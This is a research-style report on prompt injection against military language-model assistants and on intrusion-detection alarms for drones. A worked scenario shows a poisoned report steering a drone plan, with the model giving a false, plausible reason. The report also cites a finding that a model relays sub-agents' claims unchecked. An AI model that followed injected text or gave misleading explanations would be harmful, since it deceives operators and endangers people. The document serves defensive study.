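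Freestone contrasts this with programming languages, where he considers the distinction between instructions and data absolutely clear. Yet carelessly written programs have long run database commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers can fix that flaw by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets them as instructions. Today's language models have no separate input that could provide the same protection.

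### An altered report reaches the plan

Suppose a neighbouring unit files a routine report on fuel and road conditions. An adversary with a stolen login adds a few sentences that read like planning guidance and would keep drones away from a bridge if a language-model assistant followed them.

| Stage | What happens | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Headquarters forwards the report, and software splits it into passages and stores them | A new report from a known unit |
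| Retrieval | The operator asks where the drones should look before the convoy leaves; search software finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the model's input | Only the question |
| Planning | The model follows the added sentences and sends the drones to other stretches of road | Nothing |
| Explanation | The model produces a plausible reason, such as that earlier flights covered the bridge | A tidy plan with a reason |
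| Approval | The operator approves, and the station sends the orders with its genuine keys | Drones turning towards their new points |

The drones accept the orders because the adversary altered the text long before the station computed a check value for any of them.

A false instruction can also be harder to contradict than a false fact. The fusion software could compare "bridge clear at noon" with drone 2's sighting of a truck, but an instruction to leave out the bridge, like a flight order, contains no claim that can be checked against camera images.

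### Document stores, memory and other agents

A poisoned document can affect every later request that retrieves it, so the adversary may need to act only once. An adversary who can't log in to a military network could still plant such a document on a public web page. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that GenAI.mil checks Gemini's answers against stored Google search results, and that some service members feared this could corrupt its data.

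Some assistants also keep notes between sessions. If a false instruction gets into a note, deleting the original report does not remove it, and the assistant may later treat the note as part of its own records. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security and warn that poisoned memory can gradually corrupt an agent's reasoning. The review also found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defence. Each note should list its source documents, so that staff can delete a false report together with any notes based on it.

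An assistant may also receive text from other agents, such as a route-planning agent at headquarters that sends advice to a patrol's assistant. If the assistant identifies the sender only by a name in the conversation, anyone who can add text to the conversation can use that name. Ordinary software should check the sender's key before the text reaches the model, and should set the sender's permissions itself. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list 193 threats in nine categories, one of which is identity and provenance. They drafted the list with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it describes possible threats but doesn't measure how often they occur.

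A key won't help if the genuine route-planning agent has read a poisoned document and passes the instruction on. Freestone cites research in which a malicious prompt copied itself from agent to agent. Agents may also trust each other's claims too readily. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5. The review cited internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can relay claims from subordinate agents to users without verifying them.

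The tools that connect an agent to other software need checking too. Hatami and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which a malicious update made one such tool secretly send an attacker a copy of every email it processed.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, most of them from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

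Later tests used attacks from the same security company, Gray Swan, on newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for its own and rival models on 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. In December, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported results that Gray Swan had published itself, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* added results for one more model.

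| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not given | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The first three rows may not be comparable with the last three, because Gray Swan could have used different attacks. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, although it tested Claude without extra safeguards and its rivals with whatever safeguards their public versions include. The last two models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. That is a concern for armed forces, which may prefer such models because they can run on isolated networks.

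The success rate for one attempt does not reliably predict the rate for repeated attempts. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38 per cent of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured figure is 20 per cent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

Adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the model's behaviour, provide a stricter test. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A unit that looked only at the success rate per attempt would badly underestimate an attacker who can keep trying.

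A model that does well in one setting may do badly in another. Within 15 attempts, the fixed set of attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. But when the models used a web browser and attackers had ten attempts per scenario, Mythos 5 failed in 71 of 129 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 9. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but VentureBeat reported that when it operated a screen without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th.

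No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. The result is good, but if those scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar ones (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit), and they might succeed in more with over ten attempts.

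None of these tests used a military planning assistant. The testers had advantages that the patrol's adversary probably lacks, such as seeing the conversation and the model's responses. But an adversary who knows which commercial model the patrol uses could practise on a copy before sending any reports.

### What each defence costs

Filters try to detect injected instructions before the model acts on them. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 5 from 13 to 4. But adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, including some that had stopped every attack in earlier reported tests. Filters also remove some genuine text. If a filter wrongly removed 1 per cent of genuine reports and each plan used 20 reports, about 18 per cent of plans would lose at least one genuine report (1 − 0.99²⁰). Anthropic's injection results do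 not show how many ordinary tasks its filters disrupted.

Training can make the model itself more resistant. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built to find weaknesses in the company's models so that they can be fixed before release. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Training may also make a model ignore legitimate requests in documents, so a unit should compare how well the model does ordinary work before and after an update.

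Narrow permissions limit the harm a successful attack can do. The patrol's assistant can propose a plan but should not be able to send orders, delete reports or change the map. This rules out tasks that need those permissions, and such tasks are easy to list in advance. However, narrow permissions would not prevent the false search plan in the example, because the assistant needs only its normal permissions to propose it.

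Source labels mark text that comes from outside. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Labels are easy to add and probably disrupt few tasks, but they are still part of the model's input, and the model may follow a labelled instruction anyway.

The most thorough approach prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, proposes a design called CaMeL that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against fixed rules. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed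 a related design, FIDES.

For the patrol, the program might collect the reports, extract a place, time and sighting from each, and send drones to the stretches that nobody has viewed recently. A sentence in a report could not add a step telling the drones to skip the bridge. It could still introduce a false value, such as a recent sighting that never took place, but the station can check it against the drones' records.

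Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Such a design has more difficulty with tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says, such as "do what headquarters asks in its latest message".

| Defence | What can get past it | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Wording it does not recognise | 18% of plans lose a genuine report (illustrative) |
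| Model training | Attacks unlike the training examples | Varies by model; compare ordinary work before and after |
| Narrow permissions | A bad plan within the permissions | Every task that needs a missing permission |
| Source labels | An instruction the model follows anyway | Probably small |
| CaMeL | False facts in the documents | 77% completed, against 84% without it |

Narrow permissions and a fixed planning program are the best first defences for the patrol, because neither relies on recognising an attack. Having a second language model review the plan adds less protection than one might expect. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families, so the same text may work against both models.

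### Giving orders in ordinary language

Freestone thinks the problem is natural language itself. It evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so it leaves room for ambiguity and deception, and listeners have to fill the gaps from context. Designers of programming languages removed both features on purpose. An agent has to turn a loose order into an exact command, and may misinterpret the commander's intention in the process. If the operator types "check the bridge again before the convoy leaves", the assistant has to work out which bridge to check and how long before departure to check it.

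Armed forces already face this problem in communication between people. Vague orders contributed to the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, and soldiers now give orders in fixed formats and read them back. Soldiers also share training and can be punished for deceiving each other. Freestone argues that an agent has no such reason to be honest, since nobody can court-martial it. He expects the models to improve but not the language. He recommends that the Australian Army keep agents away from command systems, ban communication between agents, and use language models only where mistakes would have minor consequences.

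There is still a good case for using natural language, because people need little training to use it and it can express requests that no designer foresaw. Freestone wants the army to use language models for translation, summaries and searches, and acknowledges that rigid input formats would lose much of the models' value. He also says nobody has yet produced a battlefield language that works both between people and between people and machines. Neighbouring units will continue to write their reports in English, and an operator without an assistant may not have time to read them all.

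Freestone's argument also treats ambiguity and prompt injection as more alike than they are. Removing ambiguity would not stop prompt injection, because a false instruction can be clear. The risk also depends on the model as well as the language. In Anthropic's test of models operating a screen, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 7.14 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.54 per cent for Opus 5, with no change in the language. Freestone is more convincing when he says that the risk will not disappear and that a person has to answer for the order.

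His division of tasks into low and high stakes needs care, though. He counts summarising as low-stakes, at least in its direct effects, but a summary that leaves out the truck on the bridge could send the convoy into danger. A unit should judge the stakes by what people will do with the answer. For the patrol, this means the assistant can draft search plans, but a person should decide whether to release the convoy, using evidence that did not pass through the assistant.

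Freestone also recommends back briefing, in which the assistant restates the task in its own words before it acts. The operator could then see if the assistant had picked the wrong bridge. Back briefing gives much less protection against a poisoned report, because the assistant may restate the task correctly and then follow the false instruction while planning.

### What the operator can see

In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a false instruction makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks ordinary to the user.

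Many systems log the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The agent's written explanation can mislead them, because a model can generate a plausible reason for an action that an attacker chose. Approval screens may hide even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button marked "Schedule follow-up emails" that covers five separate operations, including a search of 50,000 customer records. When several agents share the work, there may be no screen that shows the whole chain of actions.

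The patrol's operator can open the reports behind the plan, but needs to see the exact text the model received, because a normal document viewer may hide comments and other parts of a file that the model reads. Even with the full text, the operator cannot tell which sentence changed the plan.

Running the request again without any of the text reports can help the operator find a false instruction. If the new plan sends drone 3 to the bridge, at least one report was keeping it away, and the station can show the two plans side by side. The difference may be legitimate, for example if a report describes a real flood, so the operator still has to read the reports. Removing reports one at a time could narrow the search, but it would take 20 more runs for 20 reports and would miss an instruction that the adversary had placed in two of them.

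Ordinary software can provide a simpler check by calculating from the drones' flight records when a camera last viewed each stretch of road, and displaying this beside the plan. The calculation does not use a language model, so text in a report cannot alter it. If the assistant writes that earlier flights covered the bridge, but the display shows that no camera has viewed it for three hours, the operator can see the contradiction within seconds, without knowing which report caused it.

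## Setting alarms that operators can use

A display that contradicts the plan helps only if the operator looks at it, so most systems also raise an alarm when something seems wrong. But operators learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a weapon system that correctly detected an attack by a team of testers. The operators had stopped paying attention to the warning because it was always red. In another test, the testers rebooted a system, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

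### How a detector learns what is normal

An intrusion detector is software that monitors messages for signs of an attack. Some detectors look for patterns known from earlier attacks. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they may catch new kinds of attack.

To build the second kind for the patrol, engineers would record many genuine flights and measure properties such as the time between messages, the range of each reading and how fast it changes. A model then learns from these measurements which values normally occur together. For example, when drone 2's motors work harder, its battery should drain faster. In flight, the detector scores each message by how far it departs from the learned pattern and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

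Hayden and colleagues suggest training such models on recordings from field trials and qualification tests, then updating them with recordings from missions. The recordings have to include unusual but genuine conditions, such as very cold weather, or those conditions will set off repeated false alarms. They also have to be free of attacks, since an adversary can poison this training data too.

A fault can look as strange as an attack. Hayden and colleagues would distinguish the two by considering several anomalies together. One odd battery reading is probably a glitch, but an attack is more likely if a device starts using another device's address and the readings from that address then change.

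### The 99 per cent ground robot

In October 2023 the University of South Australia (2023) announced an algorithm that was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack" on a replica of a US Army ground robot, with a false-positive rate below 2 per cent. *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot in the Face of Man-in-the-Middle* (Santoso and Finn, 2024) describes a much narrower test.

The researchers recorded 33 values from the robot ten times a second for ten minutes, including its speed, motor readings and battery level. Halfway through, they overwrote the driver's commands with data from another part of the robot's software, and the robot stopped responding to the driver. They trained a neural network on half of the data and tested it on the rest. When it classified one sample at a time, the network flagged every attack sample and 3.6 per cent of the genuine ones. Requiring three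 consecutive decisions to agree cut the false-alarm rate to 1.6 per cent. The "99%" is therefore the share of all samples that the network classified correctly. The paper describes how to detect the attack but not how to prevent it.

The network had seen the same attack in training, and a driver would soon have noticed it anyway. The network may also have partly learned to tell late samples from early ones, because all the attack samples came from the second five minutes, when the battery was lower, and battery level was one of the 33 values. Testing it on a ten-minute recording without an attack would show whether it had.

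More recent work addresses some of these problems but has not solved them. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, removed timestamps and similar fields from their drone data so that a model could not use them to guess the answer. Their best model was 81 per cent accurate, though it had the harder task of naming the type of attack. *Securing Swarms* (2025), on groups of robots, lists imbalanced datasets and a lack of labelled data among the obstacles to detecting attacks. Many detectors perform poorly against unfamiliar attack patterns, according to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026).

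### Why most alarms are false

Half of the ground robot's samples came from an attack, a far higher base rate than on a real patrol. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and one message in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 messages:

- 100 are altered, and the detector flags 99 of them;
- 99,900 are genuine, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or 4.7 per cent. In general,

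share of alarms that are real = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this formula to published detectors, again assuming that one message in 1,000 is altered. The figures for the last two, both detectors of lidar spoofing, come from the quadruped survey.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
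| Example above | 99% | 2% | 4.7% |
| Ground robot, three decisions agreeing | 100% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Shadow-Catcher | 91.2% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Check based on horizontal direction | 100% | 0.02% | 83% |

When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few percentage points of the hit rate. A buyer should therefore ask how many genuine messages the supplier used to measure the false-alarm rate. The direction check has an excellent rate, but its developers tested it on cars with roof-mounted lidar, mostly on flat roads, and drones move quite differently.

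### Two detectors that agree

Requiring two detectors to agree can remove most of the false alarms. If each has the rates in the example and their errors are independent, both flag 98 of the 100 altered messages (0.99 × 0.99) and only 40 of the 99,900 genuine ones (0.02 × 0.02 × 99,900). The share of alarms that are real rises from 4.7 to 71 per cent, but the pair misses about one more attack in 100 than a single detector does.

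The gain depends on the detectors making independent errors. Suppose one detector checks whether messages arrive on schedule, and the other checks whether a drone could have flown the reported distance since its last message. Both use the ground station's clock, so if the clock jumps, both flag the same genuine messages.

| Share of each detector's false alarms that also sets off the other | False alarms per 100,000 messages | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
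|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 40 | 98 | 71% |
| A tenth | 232 | 98 | 30% |
| Half | 1,009 | 98 | 9% |
| All | 1,998 | 98 | 4.7% |

Using two detectors helps much less if they overlap even slightly, or if both rely on the satellite position. An adversary who controls a shared source may also be able to stop both detectors from raising an alarm. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), four detectors flagged only 0 to 13 per cent of attacks on a robot's reported data.

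The ground robot shows that real errors can be far from independent. If its false alarms had been independent, three in a row would have occurred about once in 21,000 decisions (0.036³). Requiring three in a row still left a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent, so the errors must have come in runs. Repeated alarms from the same detector are therefore a weak form of agreement. For the patrol's positions, agreement between the inertial track and the camera's match to a map is a stronger check, provided that the map search does not start from the satellite position.

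### Choosing a threshold

Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. In the illustrative table below, scores for genuine messages follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A large alteration raises the average score to 3, and a small one raises it to 1.

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 genuine messages | Hit rate, large alteration | Hit rate, small alteration |
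|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 16% | 0.1% |

No threshold in the table is good. Moving the threshold changes only the detector's response bias, which is its general readiness to raise an alarm. Improving its sensitivity, which is how well it separates altered messages from genuine ones, requires better data or a better model.

In principle, an alarm is worth checking if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds the burden of the check. With 4.7 per cent of alarms real, the harm has to be at least 21 times the burden, and the loss of a convoy easily exceeds that. But the operator also needs enough time. If the patrol receives 1,000 messages an hour, the detector in the earlier example raises about 21 alarms. At three minutes each, the checks would take 63 minutes of every hour. A team should therefore work out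 how many alarms its operators can check, and set the threshold high enough to stay within that number. If the resulting hit rate is too low, the team needs a better detector or more operators.

A running total can help detect a slow, small alteration. The detector adds each message's score to the total, subtracts an allowance of 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 8. With the scores in the table, this gives roughly one false alarm in 19,000 genuine messages and catches the small alteration after about 16 messages, compared with about 740 for a threshold of 4 on single messages. The adversary can respond by making the alteration so small that the average score stays below the allowance. Genuine errors that persist in one direction, such as those from a steady wind, will also push up the total.

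Alarm thresholds tend to rise in use, and teams add exceptions for messages that keep causing false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An adversary can use any exception to avoid detection, so each one should have an owner and an expiry date.

Operators also need to know how much they can infer when no alarm sounds. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes compliance (how people respond to an alarm) from reliance (how they behave when the system is silent). A high threshold makes alarms more believable, but it also makes silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If the detector catches 2.3 per cent of small alterations, the operator should not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that there are none.

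Hayden and colleagues distinguish between logging an event, notifying the operator and responding automatically, and a detector can have a different threshold for each. Logging doesn't interrupt the operator during the mission, so its threshold can be low, as long as somebody reads the log. GAO found tests in which the attack appeared in the logs but nobody had checked them. Hayden and colleagues would interrupt a pilot only for an imminent threat to the aircraft's survival, partly because crews may switch off a system that raises too many false alarms. An automatic response needs the most caution, because an adversary might trigger it on purpose.

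### What false alarms do to people

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), volunteers, many of them computing students, judged 50 alarms about suspicious logins. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The researchers analysed results from 51 people. Participants did not know how reliable the detector was and received no feedback during the main task.

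The median share of escalated alarms that were real was 80 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. Most of this gap reflects the different proportions of real alarms the groups were given, rather than worse judgement in the second group. On average, the first group escalated 78 per cent of the real alarms and roughly 28 per cent of the false ones. At the same rates, people given 7 real and 43 false alarms would be right in about 31 per cent of their escalations. Overall accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 75 and 76 per cent.

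The second group was slower, taking an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6 in the first. Its members also caught fewer real alarms on average, 69 per cent against 78, although this difference could be due to chance. With only seven real alarms per person and sessions of under an hour, the experiment could easily have missed a decline that would matter on a long patrol.

Layman and Roden summarise earlier studies which found that people who know how often an alarm is right tend to respond to about that share of alarms. If one alarm in four is real and an operator responds to a random quarter of all alarms, three quarters of the real ones go unanswered. People who lack the information to check an alarm tend to obey all alarms or ignore them all.

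### Alarm flooding

An adversary can trigger alarms on purpose to distract operators from the real attack. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who keeps trying wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operators miss the one about the temperature.

Huang and Zhu modelled operators whose performance depends on expertise, stress and workload, and who may leave one alert unfinished when another arrives. Their software learns when to make certain categories of alert less noticeable so that the operator can finish the inspection in progress. In simulations, this reduced the risk from alert flooding by up to 20 per cent. Because the operators were simulated too, the figure is weak evidence of how much the method would help a real crew. An adversary who discovered which categories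 the software makes less noticeable could design the real attack to trigger an alert in one of them.

The patrol's operator can check 20 alarms an hour at three minutes each. If an adversary provokes 60 false alarms in an hour and the operator checks alarms in random order, one real alarm among them has about a one in three chance of being checked. Failed authentication is the easiest alarm to provoke, because anyone in radio range can send a message with a wrong code. The station should reject these messages automatically and show one line with a count, such as "412 unsigned orders rejected since 14:00". The count is still useful because a sudden rise may mean something else is going on.

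The remaining alarms should appear in order of harm and time left, as in the table of trusted messages, not order of arrival. The unit should also be slow to raise a threshold after a burst of false alarms, because the adversary may have caused the burst to get the threshold raised.

### What a useful alarm contains

"Anomaly detected: drone 2" gives the operator nothing to check. A better alarm would contain the following. The details are illustrative.

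| Part of the alarm | Example for the patrol |
|---|---|
| Which message is in doubt | Drone 2's position since 14:31, and the location of every sighting it has sent since then |
| Which sources disagree | The satellite position is 60 m east of the inertial track |
| What the operator can still trust | What drone 2's pictures show, but not where it took them; the other drones' positions are unconfirmed |
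| How long the operator has | 30 seconds before drone 2 could cross the border |

The line about trust is the easiest to get wrong, because the other drones' positions depend on the same satellite signals. Designers can write this line using the team's record of what each check depends on.

The operator's time to respond should be the margin given in the table of trusted messages, which is 30 seconds for a drone's position. That is enough time to read a short alarm and choose a prepared response, such as aborting the flight, but not to investigate.

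### Single warnings, confidence levels and sources

An alarm can also show how confident the detector is, or where the doubtful information came from. To test how much explanation helps, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues showed 20 alerts from a drone intrusion detector to 57 people with some experience of AI. The detector was wrong about six of the alerts. One group saw only the detector's verdict, another had a dashboard showing which data had led to it, and the third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

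| Display | Correct decisions | Agreement with the detector | Kept a correct first judgement when the detector was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 74% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat | 71% | 89% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved decisions, but someone who agreed with the detector every time would have scored 70 per cent. The explanations mostly led people to agree with the detector, including when they had been right to disagree. Chat seems worse for this than the dashboard, perhaps because a fluent answer makes people less inclined to look at the data. With about 19 people in each group, the three-point difference in correct decisions between chat and the dashboard is too small to mean much. The participants were also reviewing past incidents, whereas the patrol's operator may have 30 seconds.

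The researchers deliberately made the detector's confidence a poor guide to whether it was right, so their results do not show whether accurate confidence levels help. Accurate levels are hard to produce because they depend on how common attacks are. In a test where half the samples are attacks, 98.5 per cent of the ground robot's alarms are real, but with one altered message in 1,000 the figure is 5.9 per cent. A display that showed 98.5 per cent in the field would badly mislead its operator. Confidence levels should be based on the attack rates expected on patrol. Where nobody knows those rates, it is safer to show the size of the disagreement, such as "60 m apart, normally under 13 m".

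Regian and Noever (2023), in *Dangers and Solutions for Systematic Misinformation at Scale*, propose showing military personnel where a piece of information originated, who is spreading it and what those spreading it might want. Their proposal addresses misinformation, and building a prototype does not show that operators decide better with it. The idea still suits the flooded-road report. A display could show that the neighbouring unit wrote the report, that headquarters forwarded it, and that three later reports repeat it. The operator would then count one source instead of four.

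The display should depend on how much time the operator has. A patrol shown a false position has little time, so it needs a single warning with the conflicting sources beside it. An operator with five minutes to check a report of a flooded road can open the chain of sources while somebody calls the neighbouring unit. In both cases, the operator should see the conflicting data itself before any explanation written by a language model.

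## What operators notice when machine messages are altered

When a display shows an operator conflicting data, the operator still has to notice the conflict, work out its cause and choose a response. Researchers have tested these skills in simulators with airline pilots, student pilots, Air Force officers and members of the public. Participants often responded safely without identifying the cause.

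### Three stages of recognition

Suppose false satellite signals shift drone 2's reported position, so that its camera shows a river where the map shows fields. The operator first has to notice the mismatch, then attribute it to an old map, a broken receiver or an attack. The operator then has to respond, for example by disregarding the locations of the drone's sightings or bringing it home in a fallback mode.

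*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar model from research on internet fraud. In this model, a person notices something that contradicts their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines the results into a judgement. Thinking of explanations is the critical step, because someone who never considers deception can't test for it.

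An operator can sometimes respond well without knowing what went wrong. A pilot who abandons a landing because two instruments disagree is safe whichever of them is wrong. But a mistaken explanation can cause trouble later. If the patrol's operator decides that drone 2 has a broken receiver, they may send drone 3 to the same place, where it will receive the same false signals.

### Comparing camera views with a map

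An operator can compare a drone's camera view with a map by eye. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) tested how well people do this. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, each supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. The main job was to count road intersections in the camera images and keep the drones out of hazard areas.

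Participants occasionally received a message that a particular drone might have been hacked. They could then compare the drone's live camera view with its position on the map and, if the two did not match, take control and send the drone home. Each participant received 15 of these messages, and 8 were true. In those cases, the drone had turned 30 to 60 degrees away from its route while the map showed a false position.

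Participants correctly identified 78 per cent of the hacked drones and wrongly judged 16 per cent of the others to be hacked, a good result for people who had completed only a tutorial and a practice session. However, they had already received messages indicating which drone to look at, so the experiment measured how well they could check a suspicion, not whether they would have noticed the problem themselves.

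In the earlier example, an automatic detector raised 2,097 alarms, of which 99 were real. If an operator with the same detection and false-alarm rates as these participants checked each alarm, they would confirm about 77 of the real ones and 320 of the false ones. About 19 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be real, compared with 4.7 per cent of all the detector's alarms, but the operator would dismiss about 22 real attacks.

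The attacks in the experiment were also large. For illustration, a drone flying at 20 m per second that turns 30 degrees off its route would be about 620 m from its planned position after a minute. The slow drift that defeated the inertial check moved drone 2 by only 12 m in that time, which a person comparing pictures with a map would find much harder to see.

The checks had no measurable effect on the main task. Participants who spent longer on them, or got more of them wrong, counted intersections about as accurately as the rest. But every session included hacking messages, so the researchers had no comparison group without checks. Supervising six drones instead of three had no clear effect on counting or checking, but the average damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points. Participants seem to have neglected route planning first when they were busy.

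Twelve participants lost at least one drone. The paper reports this as 17 per cent of participants, but 12 out of 36 is 33 per cent. The 17 per cent figure would fit 12 of the 72 sessions.

Participants who spent longer on their checks were correct less often. Zhu and colleagues concluded that early detection is better, but difficult cases probably take longer and lead to more mistakes. Telling operators to hurry might therefore make them less accurate.

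In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues examined how people made 641 such checks, apparently in the same experiment. People compared road patterns in 59 per cent of checks (with an error rate of 15 per cent), terrain in 24 per cent (20 per cent) and landmarks such as unusual buildings in 17 per cent (19 per cent). Roads may be the best guide, but with this number of checks, a gap of about five points could easily be due to chance.

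*Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) statistically analysed the order in which participants acted and found two dominant strategies. Neither led to significantly more correct decisions, so there is little reason yet to make every operator follow one of them.

The location of the check may matter more, because some places are easier to recognise than others. Elfar and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of locations, trained a model on the answers, and used it to plan routes and recommend times for a check. The patrol could more simply mark a few distinctive places along the road in advance. It should vary which ones it uses, since an adversary who knew the schedule could start a false drift just after a check.

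### Noticing a problem but misjudging its cause

Gontar and colleagues told 22 pilots they were taking part in a study of cockpit design. The pilots then flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand. For one group, a ground-based navigation beacon falsely indicated that the aircraft had already passed over it, which could lead a pilot to turn too early. The other group had a genuine beacon. Each pilot flew the approach once with no warning and once after an air traffic controller said the aircraft might be under cyber attack.

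| Beacon | Wrong turns without a warning | Wrong turns with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Genuine | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The correct warning seems to have helped, and the false one seems to have led three pilots to make a mistake. With so few pilots, neither difference is statistically significant.

The effects on attention were clearer. Gontar and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds from the moment of the attack, or from the same point in flights without one. With a genuine beacon and no warning, pilots spent 60 per cent of their looking time on speed, height and attitude, which they needed to fly safely. This fell to 35 per cent in the group with a false beacon and no warning. A false warning reduced it to 39 per cent, so it took almost as much attention away from flying as a real attack did.

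Workload followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, pilots rated it at 24 with no attack or warning, 37 with a false warning, 42 with an attack and a correct warning, and 49 with an attack and no warning. Warning pilots of an attack therefore probably reduces their workload, although a false warning increases it.

Gontar and colleagues report, however, that the pilots did not consider an attack when trying to explain the problem. When asked what would have helped, the pilots said they wanted to know more about which systems an attacker could affect. The controller had refused further radio contact, supposedly for security reasons, so they couldn't ask for a second opinion.

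By chance, pilots in the attack group had flown far more hours than those in the other group, an average of 6,063 compared with 951. This makes the comparison less reliable, but inexperience can't explain the attack group's mistakes.

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots on three simulated flights in a small aircraft. False data drew them towards the wrong airport on one flight and the wrong runway on another. On the remaining flight, the displayed speed dropped to zero soon after take-off. The pilots had no alarms and no air traffic control.

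| Experience | Students | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Few hours, no licence | 7 | 52 seconds |
| Private licence, some with an instrument rating | 14 | 47 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42 seconds |

The more experienced students also got into fewer dangerous situations and were more likely to use the radio when unsure. But students at every level appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, so those who reacted quickly had not necessarily diagnosed the problem correctly.

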